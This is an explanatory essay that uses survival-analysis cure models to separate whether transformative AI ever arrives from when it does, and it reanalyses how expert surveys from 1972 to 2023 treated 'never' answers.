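# Separating whether from when in forecasts of transformative AI and its risks

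## The chance that something ever happens and the date if it does

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Forecasts of it come from surveys of researchers, prediction platforms, models that extrapolate trends in computing power, and individuals who publish their own probabilities. Most give a probability and a date. For example, the AI researchers who answered a large 2023 survey put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND. Forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI often have the same form, with a date such as the end of the century.

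A forecast like "50% by 2047" combines a belief about how likely something is ever to happen with a belief about when it will happen if it does. Sarma and colleagues describe experts as disagreeing "not just on timing but also on feasibility", yet someone who doubts feasibility and someone who expects slow progress can give the same number. Medical statisticians faced this problem in the 1940s, when they had to describe groups of cancer patients in which some would die of the disease and others never would. Much of their work, though not all, applies to AI forecasts.

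### Two forecasters, one number

Suppose Nora and Carl both give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Nora thinks either present methods will produce it or nothing ever will, and she puts the probability that it ever arrives at 55%. If it is going to arrive, she expects it soon, with about a 12% chance in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Carl is certain that it will arrive but thinks it may take a while, with about a 3.5% chance each year until it does.

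Two standard terms help here. The cumulative probability, F(t), is the probability that the event has happened by time t. The hazard is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Carl's hazard is constant, and a constant hazard λ leaves a probability of e^(−λt) that the wait is still going on after t years. The two cumulative curves meet at year 20 and then part for good:

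| Years from now | Nora (soon or never) | Carl (certain but slow) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 38% | 29% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 55% | 75% |
| 100 | 55% | 97% |

A survey that asked only about year 20 would record no disagreement between them, although they would have good reason to plan differently.

Few real forecasters hold Nora's view in its pure form. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came close in June 2025, when he wrote that for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work) it was "this decade or bust" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He argued that progress had come from multiplying the computing power of training runs more than fourfold a year, which could not continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and GDP. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, where the easy gains would run out too. But Patel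 immediately clarified that by "bust" he meant a lower probability per year. He also called his timelines lognormal, and a lognormal distribution has a long right tail but still adds up to 1, so it implies that AGI eventually arrives. If he meant that literally, Patel is a Carl whose hazard drops after 2030. Readers could not have inferred this from his even-odds date of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does.

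### The cure model

*Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces the mathematics to J. W. Boag, who in 1949 was studying how long people lived after cancer treatment at a number of centres in England. A lognormal curve fitted the survival times of those who died quite well. But Boag saw that if doctors had caught the disease early in most of a sample, many patients would still be alive and free of symptoms ten years later, and no curve fitted to the deaths alone could account for them. He therefore assumed that treatment had permanently cured a fraction of the patients and fitted the lognormal to the rest, using data on 121 women with breast cancer. An exponential curve, which a constant hazard produces, fitted these data slightly better, but Boag kept the lognormal because it also suited the other cancers he studied. From the same data,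 Maller and colleagues estimate the cured share at 30%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 48%.

Berkson and Gage took up the idea in 1952. *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) credits the two papers jointly with what is now the standard model. Researchers have since applied it well outside medicine, to released prisoners, who may or may not reoffend, and to borrowers, most of whom never default.

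In symbols, the cure model is

F(t) = π · F_u(t)

where π is the probability that the event ever happens and F_u(t) is the probability that it has happened by time t, given that it happens at some time. The u stands for "uncured". F_u is the conditional timing, and it always climbs to 1. F climbs only as far as π. What remains, 1 − π, is the never-probability, which medical statisticians call the cure fraction. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, reach the same formula by giving every cured patient an infinite survival time. Medicine even has separate words for the two parts, which appear for example in *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models* (2025): "incidence" for π and "latency" for the timing. Nora has π = 0.55 and F_u(20) = 0.91, and the product is 0.50. Carl has π = 1, so his F and his F_u are the same curve.

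"Conditional" here means conditional only on arrival. Forecasters also condition on other things, and the different conditions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, largely assume that present trends in AI investment and progress will persist, and they set aside a long stagnation. A date that is conditional on those trends persisting belongs to neither F nor F_u.

Most published forecasts are dates, so it matters how π affects a date. The unconditional probability reaches q at the time t when π · F_u(t) = q, or equivalently F_u(t) = q/π. The unconditional q-quantile is therefore the conditional (q/π)-quantile. Nora's unconditional 50% date is 20 years away. That date is the 91% point of her conditional distribution, which has a median less than six years away.

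Because F_u cannot exceed 1, no date solves the equation when q is larger than π. In particular, a forecaster has an unconditional median only if π is at least one half. (If π is exactly one half, the median is the last moment at which the event could happen, and with a constant hazard there is no such moment.) The next table keeps Carl's conditional timing fixed and lowers only his probability that the event will ever happen.

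| Probability of ever arriving (π) | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 20 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 22 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 28 | none |
| 0.6 | 5.3 | 52 | none |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | none | none |

The median moves by 32 years between the first row and the fourth, though the forecaster has not changed his mind about how fast AI will come if it comes. The early dates hardly move. A 5% chance that it never comes pushes the 90% date out by nearly two decades, and if that chance is above 10%, there is no 90% date. So when a published median moves from 20 years to 28, the forecaster may have come to expect slower progress or may have begun to doubt that AI will come at all, and readers can't tell which from the median alone.

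The model has an odder effect on the hazard. Nora's conditional hazard is a constant 12% a year, but her overall hazard is not constant. It equals

h(t) = λ · π e^(−λt) / (1 − π + π e^(−λt))

and the fraction after λ is the probability that the event is still to come, given that it has not come yet. That probability shrinks as empty years go by, because each one is evidence for the wall. Nora's overall hazard starts at 6.6% a year, falls to 3.2% after ten empty years and to 1.2% after twenty. Maller and colleagues give the matching formula for a patient: the chance that someone who has survived to time t is cured is (1 − π)/(1 − F(t)). Put Nora's numbers in, and her belief in "never" rises from 45% today to 90% after 20 years without the event, and to 95% after 26. Carl, after the same 20 years, stands exactly where he started, with another 20 years to his median.

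Epidemiologists see this effect in any group of people whose risks differ. Those at highest risk tend to fall ill first, so the average risk among the rest declines even if no one's own risk has changed. According to *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation*, the average hazard among those not yet infected falls at a rate equal to the variance of their hazards. For Nora, the mixture is of two possible worlds, one with a hazard of 12% and one with a hazard of zero, and her overall hazard falls fastest when she is most uncertain which one she is in.

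But a falling hazard does not prove that "never" has any probability. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes an imaginary trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk. In the control group, carriers have a constant hazard of 0.5 and the others 0.1. The researchers can estimate only the survival curve of the whole group, whose hazard starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 even though nobody is immune. Similarly, a forecaster whose yearly probability of AGI drops after 2030 could be mixing a scenario in which AGI is likely to come soon with one in which it is likely to take longer, while giving "never" no probability.

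### How long is long enough

If F is known only up to some year T, π could be anything from F(T) to 1, because the missing arrivals could all come after T. Assuming a shape for F_u, such as a constant hazard, gives an estimate of π, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption. It is better to observe for longer. Follow-up is sufficient when nearly every case able to have the event would already have had it. Almost all the survivors are then cured, and the height at which the survival curve flattens estimates the cure fraction.

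Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, demonstrate this with the 261 patients in one arm of a leukaemia trial called S1203. The event was death, relapse, or the end of the initial treatment without complete remission. The longest follow-up was 7.28 years, but the last event came at 4.60 years, after which the survival curve is flat at about 0.33. When they cut the same data off at one year, events continue almost until the cutoff and the curve never reaches a plateau. It is then impossible to tell from the curve whether a third of the patients were cured or a tenth.

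Judging a plateau by eye is a subjective business, so Mudunkotuwa and colleagues add a numerical check, which Selukar and Othus devised in 2023. Write S_u for the share of uncured patients who are still event-free and S for the same share among all patients, and let τ be the end of follow-up. The check is the ratio

r = S_u(τ) / S(τ)

A small r means that few uncured patients have yet to have their event. The recommended upper limit for r is 0.05, and the estimated cure fraction must also exceed 0.025. The leukaemia arm easily meets both conditions. Its fitted curve gives a cure fraction of 0.322, with S_u = 0.0020 and S = 0.323 at 7.28 years, so r = S_u/S = 0.006.

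Mudunkotuwa and colleagues assess the one-year cut only by eye, but r can also be calculated from their fitted curve. At one year, 28% of the uncured and 51% of the whole arm are still event-free, so r is about 0.55, eleven times the limit. Reading the cure fraction from the height of the curve at that point would give 51%, while the full data give 32%. Silva-Resende and colleagues point out that stopping early usually overestimates the cure fraction. They also solve for the length of follow-up that a study needs. A similar calculation shows that the leukaemia curve first passes the ratio check after roughly 4.3 years.

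None of this makes a plateau conclusive. In Boag's breast cancer data, the curve flattens at about 90 months, but there is one more death at 120.6 months. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also report a transplant study of 48 patients, with at most 1.6 years of follow-up, in which a cure model looked doubtful on the full data but became acceptable when they cut the data at one year. Shorter follow-up should make a cure model harder to justify, so they suspect that the quality of reporting changed when the study stopped actively monitoring its patients. The strict version of the condition, that no uncured patient could have the event after the study ends, hardly ever holds, since cancer can very rarely come back after 20 years. Yuen and Musta therefore require only that an uncured patient's chance of having the event after the study ends be very small, say below 1%.

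The ratio also works on a forecaster's curve, with the last date in the questionnaire as the end of follow-up. Nora's ratio is 0.09/0.50, or 0.18, at year 20, which fails, and 0.018 at year 40, which passes. Questions that stop at year 20 will not reveal her 45% for "never", but adding one about year 40 almost will.

### One world and many respondents

The trial is an imperfect analogy for forecasts of transformative AI. Doctors could in principle count the share of its 261 patients who never relapse, but there is only one world, and transformative AI will arrive in it at most once. *Approximate Bayesian inference for mixture cure models* (2018) stresses that cure describes populations, not individuals, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues likewise advise against using the model to sort individual patients into cured and uncured. Nora's 55% is a degree of belief about a single case, not a share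 of any population.

The formulas still apply, because degrees of belief obey the same rules of probability as shares of patients. But there is no plateau from which to estimate π, so Nora has to base hers on argument. If AI arrives, she learns that the wall was not there. If it doesn't, she can grow more confident in the wall, but how quickly depends on the 12% she assumed at the outset. The cases also differ because whether a treatment has cured a patient is already a fact about the patient's body, even if no doctor can detect it, while whether humanity ever builds transformative AI may depend on decisions nobody has made yet.

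Surveys do reintroduce a population, but it consists of respondents, and a share of respondents is not a degree of belief. Suppose there are two panels of ten experts, all with Carl's conditional timing. On the doubtful panel, every expert puts the probability of AI ever arriving at 60%. On the divided panel, six experts are certain that it will arrive and four are certain that it never will. Both panels have an average π of 60% and the same average cumulative curve, 0.6 · F_u(t). But if every expert is asked for a 50% date, the median reply is 52 years on the doubtful panel and 20 on the divided panel. If the survey offered a box marked "never", four experts on the divided panel would tick it and none on the doubtful panel would. Twenty years without AI would also lower every doubtful expert's probability that it ever arrives, but would not change that probability for anyone on the divided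 panel, because they were all certain to begin with.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* (2026) that individual experts already have broad distributions for when transformative AI will arrive, and that the expert community as a whole has a broader one. For example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his 80% interval for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. A pooled curve combines each expert's uncertainty with the disagreement among experts. That may be fine for a reader who wants a single best-guess distribution, and Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than mix the views of three well-known forecasters. But the pooled curve is not enough to show how seriously experts take "never", because a 40% chance of "never" could mean that every expert has substantial doubt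 or that a minority is certain it will never happen.

### Three meanings of "never"

The cure model combines every reason F stays below 1 into one number, 1 − π. People who say that AI will "never" reach some level may mean that it is impossible, either because no machine could do it or because no one could ever work out how to build one. The closest medical case is an immune person, such as the malaria-immune children Maller and colleagues mention, who will never develop the disease however long they are followed.

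Others mean that something will prevent it, such as a war or a lasting ban, even though the machine is feasible and people would otherwise have built it. Statisticians call such an obstacle a competing event, and Maller and colleagues note that the mixture cure model is a special case of competing risks analysis. A sceptic about the technology and a believer in effective bans might therefore agree on 1 − π while disagreeing about almost everything else.

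Sometimes "never" only means later than the last date anyone asked about. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability* (2026) counts a patient as cured if the event has not happened by a fixed horizon H. π then becomes F(H), which a study of length H can measure, but its value changes with H. Carl, who is certain that AI will arrive, would have a "cure fraction" of 50% at a horizon of 20 years, 25% at 40 years and 3% at 100. Nora's would be 50% at 20 years and 45% from 40 years on. Oncologists use a similar convention when they regard leukaemia patients as cured after five years, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues warn against mistaking such a rule for sufficient follow-up. They add that in studies of mortality nobody is literally immune to the event, so "cured" can only mean that the hazard has become negligible.

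AI forecasts seldom separate these meanings. Ord gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years for transformative AI, which leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than 100 years or never arrives. That 10% could include an arrival in year 150, a permanent ban, and the possibility that transformative AI cannot be built. Asking whether it will ever happen would separate the late arrival from the other two, but would still group the ban with impossibility.

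## The 2012–2013 expert survey that let people answer "never"

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, ran an online survey that gave doubtful experts a box marked "never" next to the menu of years. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they report 170 replies from the 549 people they invited, who came from four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference called Philosophy and Theory of AI (PT-AI). Most of them did theoretical work, and many were critical of large claims about AI. The second had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI, where most people did technical work and thought the field should return to building general intelligence. The third consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth of the 100 most cited living authors in the field. Some people belonged to more than one group and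 had their reply counted once for each, so somewhat fewer than 170 people replied.

To avoid loaded terms, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". The timing question began "By what year would you see" and named three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, "for such HLMI to exist". Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. For each probability they could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or click "never". The medians were as follows:

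| Group | Invited | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI conference | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Participants in the AGI conferences gave 42% of the replies, which helps explain why the overall 50% date is 2040 even though the other three groups gave 2048 or later.

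Two respondents clicked "never" for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom report these counts below their main results but leave the "never" answers out of all the averages.

### What leaving out the clicks does

A median can easily include "never" if it is counted as later than any year. For the 90% date, 142 respondents gave a year, with a median of 2075, and 28 answered "never". About 71 of the years given were later than 2075, so together with the "never" answers, about 99 of the 170 respondents, a majority, did not expect to reach 90% confidence by 2075. The median of all 170 replies falls at about the 60th percentile of the years given.

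Müller and Bostrom do not give that percentile, but it can be estimated from the averages they do give. The mean 90% date is 2183, more than a century after the median, and the standard deviation is 396 years. A lognormal curve that starts in 2013 and has the same median and mean would have a standard deviation of 434 years, which is fairly close. For the 50% date the match is closer still, at 157 years against 153. Reading the new medians from these curves gives:

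| Probability | Gave a year | Clicked "never" | Published median | Estimated median with "never" included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 168 | 2 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 50% | 163 | 7 | 2040 | 2042 |
| 90% | 142 | 28 | 2075 | about 2100 |

People tend to give round years, so the true median for the 90% date could differ considerably from the estimate. But the 50% date hardly changes, while the 90% date moves by about 25 years.

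Including the "never" answers changes the mean much more. If each "never" is entered as the year 5000, the last option on the menu, the mean 90% date moves from 2183 to 2647. If "never" is taken literally, as an infinitely distant date, the mean is infinite.

Because the three published medians leave out the "never" clicks, they also describe three different groups: 168 people for the 10% date (2022), 163 for the 50% date (2040) and 142 for the 90% date (2075). The people who drop out at the higher probabilities are the ones with the most doubt. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts think HLMI will "very likely (with 90% probability)" exist by 2075. That is true of the typical respondent among the 142 who thought 90% could be reached at all.

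### How much doubt the clicks imply

The clicks contain more information than a simple count of sceptics. As with Carl's missing dates, a "never" at 90% implies a never-probability above 10%, a "never" at 50% implies one above one half, and a "never" at 10% implies one above 90%. Suppose that everyone who clicked "never" for a lower probability also clicked it for the higher ones, and that all 170 respondents answered all three parts. The panel then divides like this:

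| Clicked "never" for | Replies | Never-probability |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 142 | 0–10% |
| 90% only | 21 | 10–50% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 50–90% |
| all three | 2 | 90–100% |

Putting everyone at the bottom of their range gives the smallest possible mean never-probability:

(21 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.90) / 170 = 6.4 / 170 ≈ 3.8%

Putting everyone at the top gives the largest:

(142 × 0.10 + 21 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.90 + 2 × 1.00) / 170 = 31.2 / 170 ≈ 18.4%

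More than half of the gap between the two comes from the 142 people who did not click "never". Someone certain that HLMI will arrive and someone who sees a 9% chance that it never will would both give a year for 90%, so their answers don't reveal the difference. Asking for a 99% date as well would have helped a good deal.

The width of the range matters for the survey's best-known result. Averaging the 170 forecasts gives a cumulative curve that levels off at the panel's mean probability of HLMI ever arriving. That mean is somewhere between 81.6% and 96.2%, so the curve may never reach 90%, in 2075 or any other year. For example, with the 28 people who clicked the box placed at the midpoints of their ranges, the curve reaches 90% only if the other 142 have a mean never-probability below about 3.7%. The survey did not collect never-probabilities from those 142 people.

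Of the 28 people who used the "never" box, 21 still thought HLMI more likely than not to arrive at some point, and only two were nearly sure that it would never exist. In that respect they resemble the doubtful panel of ten experts more than the divided one, where the sceptics were certain.

The first assumption behind these bounds, that the clicks are nested, requires only that respondents were consistent, since nobody can coherently give a year for 50% and say that 10% will never be reached. Müller and Bostrom promised to post the raw data, which would show whether respondents were consistent, but the results page on the conference website, PT-AI's *ai polls*, now has only a reference to the published chapter.

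The assumption that everyone answered is weaker. The questionnaire's first question listed research approaches that might lead to HLMI, and the last option was "No method will ever contribute to this aim". About 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked it. If they meant this literally, they should all have clicked "never" for all three dates, but only two people clicked it for the 10% date. The other 28 or so either gave a year for something they had just ruled out or skipped the timing question. If they all skipped it and were all certain that HLMI would never exist, the panel's mean probability of "never" could be as high as 33%.

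That is probably too much to read into one tick. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so at least some of the 30 seem to have given ordinary dates. A comment from one respondent, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* suggests a reason. He complained that the list had no option for people who doubted that the aim would ever be achieved but weren't convinced that it wouldn't be. Mild doubters who wanted to register some scepticism could therefore tick only the absolute option.

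### Who stayed away, and what the others meant

The bounds apply to people who replied, and 379 of those invited did not. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". If many others refused for the same reason, the respondents include too few sceptics.

Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether non-respondents held different views. They picked 28 at random from the PT-AI and most-cited groups and urged them by personal email to take part, and three did. The one from PT-AI gave dates later than the group's medians but earlier than its means, and the two from the most-cited group gave dates earlier than both. This is mildly reassuring, but three people are very few, and the 25 who refused twice are the ones most likely to resemble Dreyfus. Without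 any assumption about the 379 people who didn't respond, the mean probability of "never" among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 1% to 75%.

The comments also show how much an answer of "never" depends on how people read the question. J. Mark Bishop wrote that he was forced to answer "never" because he could not seriously imagine an algorithm with the overall understanding needed to do most professions at once, though he thought machines might match or exceed people in some narrow professional domains. An anonymous respondent thought the same definition might be too easy, and might already have been met, depending on how one divides up the professions and whether a system built specially for each one counts. The two hardly disagree about how AI will develop, but because they read the definition differently, one answered "never" and the other could have answered 2012.

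Others had doubts that don't fit under either "impossible" or "prevented". The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thought that "unknown unknowns" mattered most to both the plausibility and the timing of HLMI. He compared the field to the project of mechanising mathematics, which looked much more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel had proved his incompleteness theorem. His point was that AI could meet an unforeseen obstacle, not that Gödel's theorem itself was one. Tom Dietterich, who works on machine learning, didn't see what incentive anyone would have to build HLMI with broad powers to act, so on his account it might be feasible but never built. Ted Goertzel was certain that HLMI would come but very uncertain when, which is roughly Carl's position.

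Later in the questionnaire, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to say how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that, and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The same assumption applied to a question about good and bad outcomes. This is a sound way to separate whether from when if respondents accept the assumption, but Bishop did not. He wrote that his view forced him to answer zero here too, although a person can think HLMI impossible and still have an opinion about how quickly machines would surpass humans if it did exist. Ziemke had warned that "non-believers" made to imagine HLMI would give answers that were hard to interpret. The mean for 30 years is 62%, well below the median, and there is no way of knowing how many respondents gave low answers because they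 doubted that HLMI would ever exist.

### The same doubt in other polls

Six years earlier, a much larger share of a different audience had said "never". The AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College in 2006 marked half a century since the workshop that gave the field its name, and the organisers polled the audience with wireless voting devices. Müller was there, and he and Bostrom later obtained and published some of the results. One question asked for the earliest that machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence":

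| Answer | Votes | Share of all voters | Share of those who did not say "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% | 8% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% | 4% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% | 19% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% | 68% |
| Never | 50 | 41% | – |

Only 23 of the 123 voters, or 19%, expected such machines within 50 years. Those 23 were 32% of the 73 who thought it would happen at all. Both figures are correct, but the 19% is roughly an unconditional probability, while the 32% describes timing given arrival. Leaving out the "never" answers, as Müller and Bostrom did with their own survey, would turn the 19% into 32%.

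If each vote is the voter's 50% date, a "never" at Dartmouth means the same as a "never" at 50% in the later survey, and the shares are 41% at Dartmouth and 4% in the later survey. Each of the 50 "never" voters at Dartmouth would have put the probability of never above one half, so the mean across all voters there would be at least 20%. That is more than the upper bound for the later panel, so doubts that the later survey could not detect cannot explain the whole gap.

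The wording is probably part of the explanation. Two other questions on the same day asked when people would understand the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. The share of voters who said "never" was 21% for the brain's basic operations and 14% for its architecture. If the 110 people who voted on architecture were all among the 123 who voted on intelligence, at least 22 people must have thought that we would one day understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. They may have had something like consciousness in mind. *AI@50 Survey*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, reports the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that people may have read the question that way. He also thought that many of the voters were students. The later survey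 asked only about doing most jobs as well as a typical person, and nearly half of its replies came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on general AI.

The oldest poll of this kind had no "never" option. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. It asked how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level, and the last option was "more than 50". Michie published the answers only as a graph, which Müller and Bostrom transcribed as 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These figures add up to only 62%, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and a median of 50 years, which fits that reading. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*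 describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

If the figures are read as head counts, the 25 people in the last category make up 40% of respondents, not 25%. We can't recover how many of them meant "in about 2040" and how many meant "never". The Dartmouth vote shows how much such a category can conceal. Without a "never" button, its 50 sceptics would presumably have joined the 50 who chose "more than 50 years", making 81% of the room. Michie's 40% should therefore be compared with that 81%, not with the 41% who chose "more than 50 years". On this reading, experts in 2006 were far more doubtful than those in 1972 that such machines would arrive within half a century, though the Dartmouth question also required more of the machines.

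A later survey had no "never" option but let people enter any number of years. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, recruited respondents at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete replies. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI being able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do, either through many narrow systems combined or through one broadly capable system. They treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". They believed that this matched Müller and Bostrom's limit, which was actually the year 5000, about 3,000 years away. Some respondents confirmed in the comments that their huge numbers meant "never" or "impossible".

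Fifteen people gave at least one such answer:

| What AI would be able to do | "Never" answers (of 164) |
|---|---|
| 50% of human tasks, narrow systems | 5 |
| 90%, narrow systems | 6 |
| 90%, one broad system | 8 |
| 99%, narrow systems | 15 |
| 99%, one broad system | 15 |

The same people answered on the same day, so the increase in "never" answers from five to 15 comes from the definition alone. Seven of the ten extra answers appear between 90% and 99% of tasks if the systems are broad, and nine of the ten if they are narrow. Many of these sceptics seem to think the difficulty is in the last tenth of human work.

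Typing a number above 5,000 is a clumsy way to say "never", and some people will have typed 500 or 1,000 to mean the same thing, so 15 is probably an undercount. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say which of the three probabilities the extreme answers were for, so we can infer only that each of the 15 had a never-probability above 10% for the 99% scenarios. If we exclude seven other replies with inconsistent or missing answers, the mean never-probability for those scenarios could be anything from about 1% to 19%.

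They discarded the extreme answers before the main analysis, much as Müller and Bostrom had, and fitted a gamma distribution to each remaining forecast. A gamma distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over future dates, which leaves none for "never". Someone who saw, say, an 8% chance that the machines would never arrive could still give an ordinary 90% date, and the results then counted that person as certain that they would arrive eventually.

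## The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers and the curves fitted to it

The best-known forecast in the field, the 50% chance by 2047, also relies on gamma distributions. It comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts and academic collaborators have run since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. For the 2023 round, they emailed about 20,000 authors from six venues, offered $50 to take part, and got replies from 15%. AI Impacts has since published a newer round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the 2023 round is the largest and its raw answers are public.

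The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which now means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That is a much higher bar than the one Müller and Bostrom set with "most human professions". Other respondents forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The headline dates are:

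| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues took these dates from a fitted curve; no respondent gave them directly. How they built the curve determines how it treats a respondent's belief that the event will never happen.

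### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half answered fixed-probabilities questions, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI or FAOL to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered fixed-years questions, which asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in the 2016 survey that later rounds kept for consistency.

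Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a flexible family of curves for waiting times, with a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ

For each respondent, "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" chose the k and θ that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. It then averaged all respondents' curves year by year. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

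The integral is divided by Γ(k), which is the same integral taken to infinity. F(t) therefore approaches 1 as t grows, whatever k and θ are, and so does the average of many such curves. As a result, the fitted curves represent a respondent's doubt about whether HLMI will ever arrive as a belief that it will arrive late.

Nora, the soon-or-never forecaster, is an extreme example of this. She would give HLMI a 38% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 55% within 40. The best-fitting gamma curve has a shape of about 0.25 and a scale of about 580 years. It gives 40%, 47% and 56% at those dates, close to her answers, and takes more than 400 years to reach 90%. Nora thinks that if HLMI hasn't come within 40 years, it almost certainly never will, but the curve describes a forecast in which HLMI is certain to come and could easily take centuries.

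In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They surveyed a similar group in 2019 and also fitted gamma curves, but they note that some respondents may believe that HLMI will never be achieved. When they smoothed the answers without assuming a particular formula, the resulting curve was less steep than their main one. They think this is partly because the main curve is forced to reach 100%.

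### What happened to people who answered "never"

The 2023 questions are nearly identical to those in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The 2022 questionnaire has blank fields labelled "years" or "%" and no "never" option. In later questions about the consequences of HLMI, respondents are told to "assume that HLMI will exist at some point", but the timing questions do not ask how likely that is.

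Some people typed "never" or "infinity" into the years field anyway. In the 2022 data, Grace and colleagues replaced these words with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given. In the 2023 data they replaced them with 100,000,000 years. A number this large leaves a visible trace in the averages, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists alongside the medians. These are the fixed-probabilities answers, in years from 2023:

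| Probability | HLMI, median | HLMI, mean | FAOL, median | FAOL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 41 | 40 | 508,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,310 | 70 | 784,000 |
| 90% | 50 | 457,000 | 100 | 1,010,000 |

We can estimate from the means how many people wrote "never". There were 875 fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI, so a mean of 457,000 years for the 90% date implies a total of 400 million years, or four answers of 100 million. The mean for the 50% date is only 1,310 years. A single "never" would have pushed it above 100,000, so nobody wrote "never" there. About half of the 774 people who forecast FAOL were asked fixed-probabilities questions, and their means correspond to roughly two, three and four "never" answers for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. These counts are upper limits, since anyone who typed an enormous number would also have raised the mean.

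Only four of 875 people (0.5%) answered "never", whereas 16% did for the 90% date when Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" button. The two groups differ, and AI improved a great deal in the ten years between the surveys. But the newer definition is also much harder to satisfy, which should have produced more "never" answers. The newer survey had no "never" button, which probably explains a good part of the difference. People who might have clicked it could instead type a large round number, and 15% of the FAOL respondents put the 90% date at 500 years or more.

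Respondents could also leave the field blank, but Grace and colleagues then dropped the whole answer as incomplete. They dropped 568 answers for this reason across all the survey's milestones, about 3% of the total. The results therefore leave out anyone who gave years for 10% and 50% but left 90% blank because they thought the probability would never get that high.

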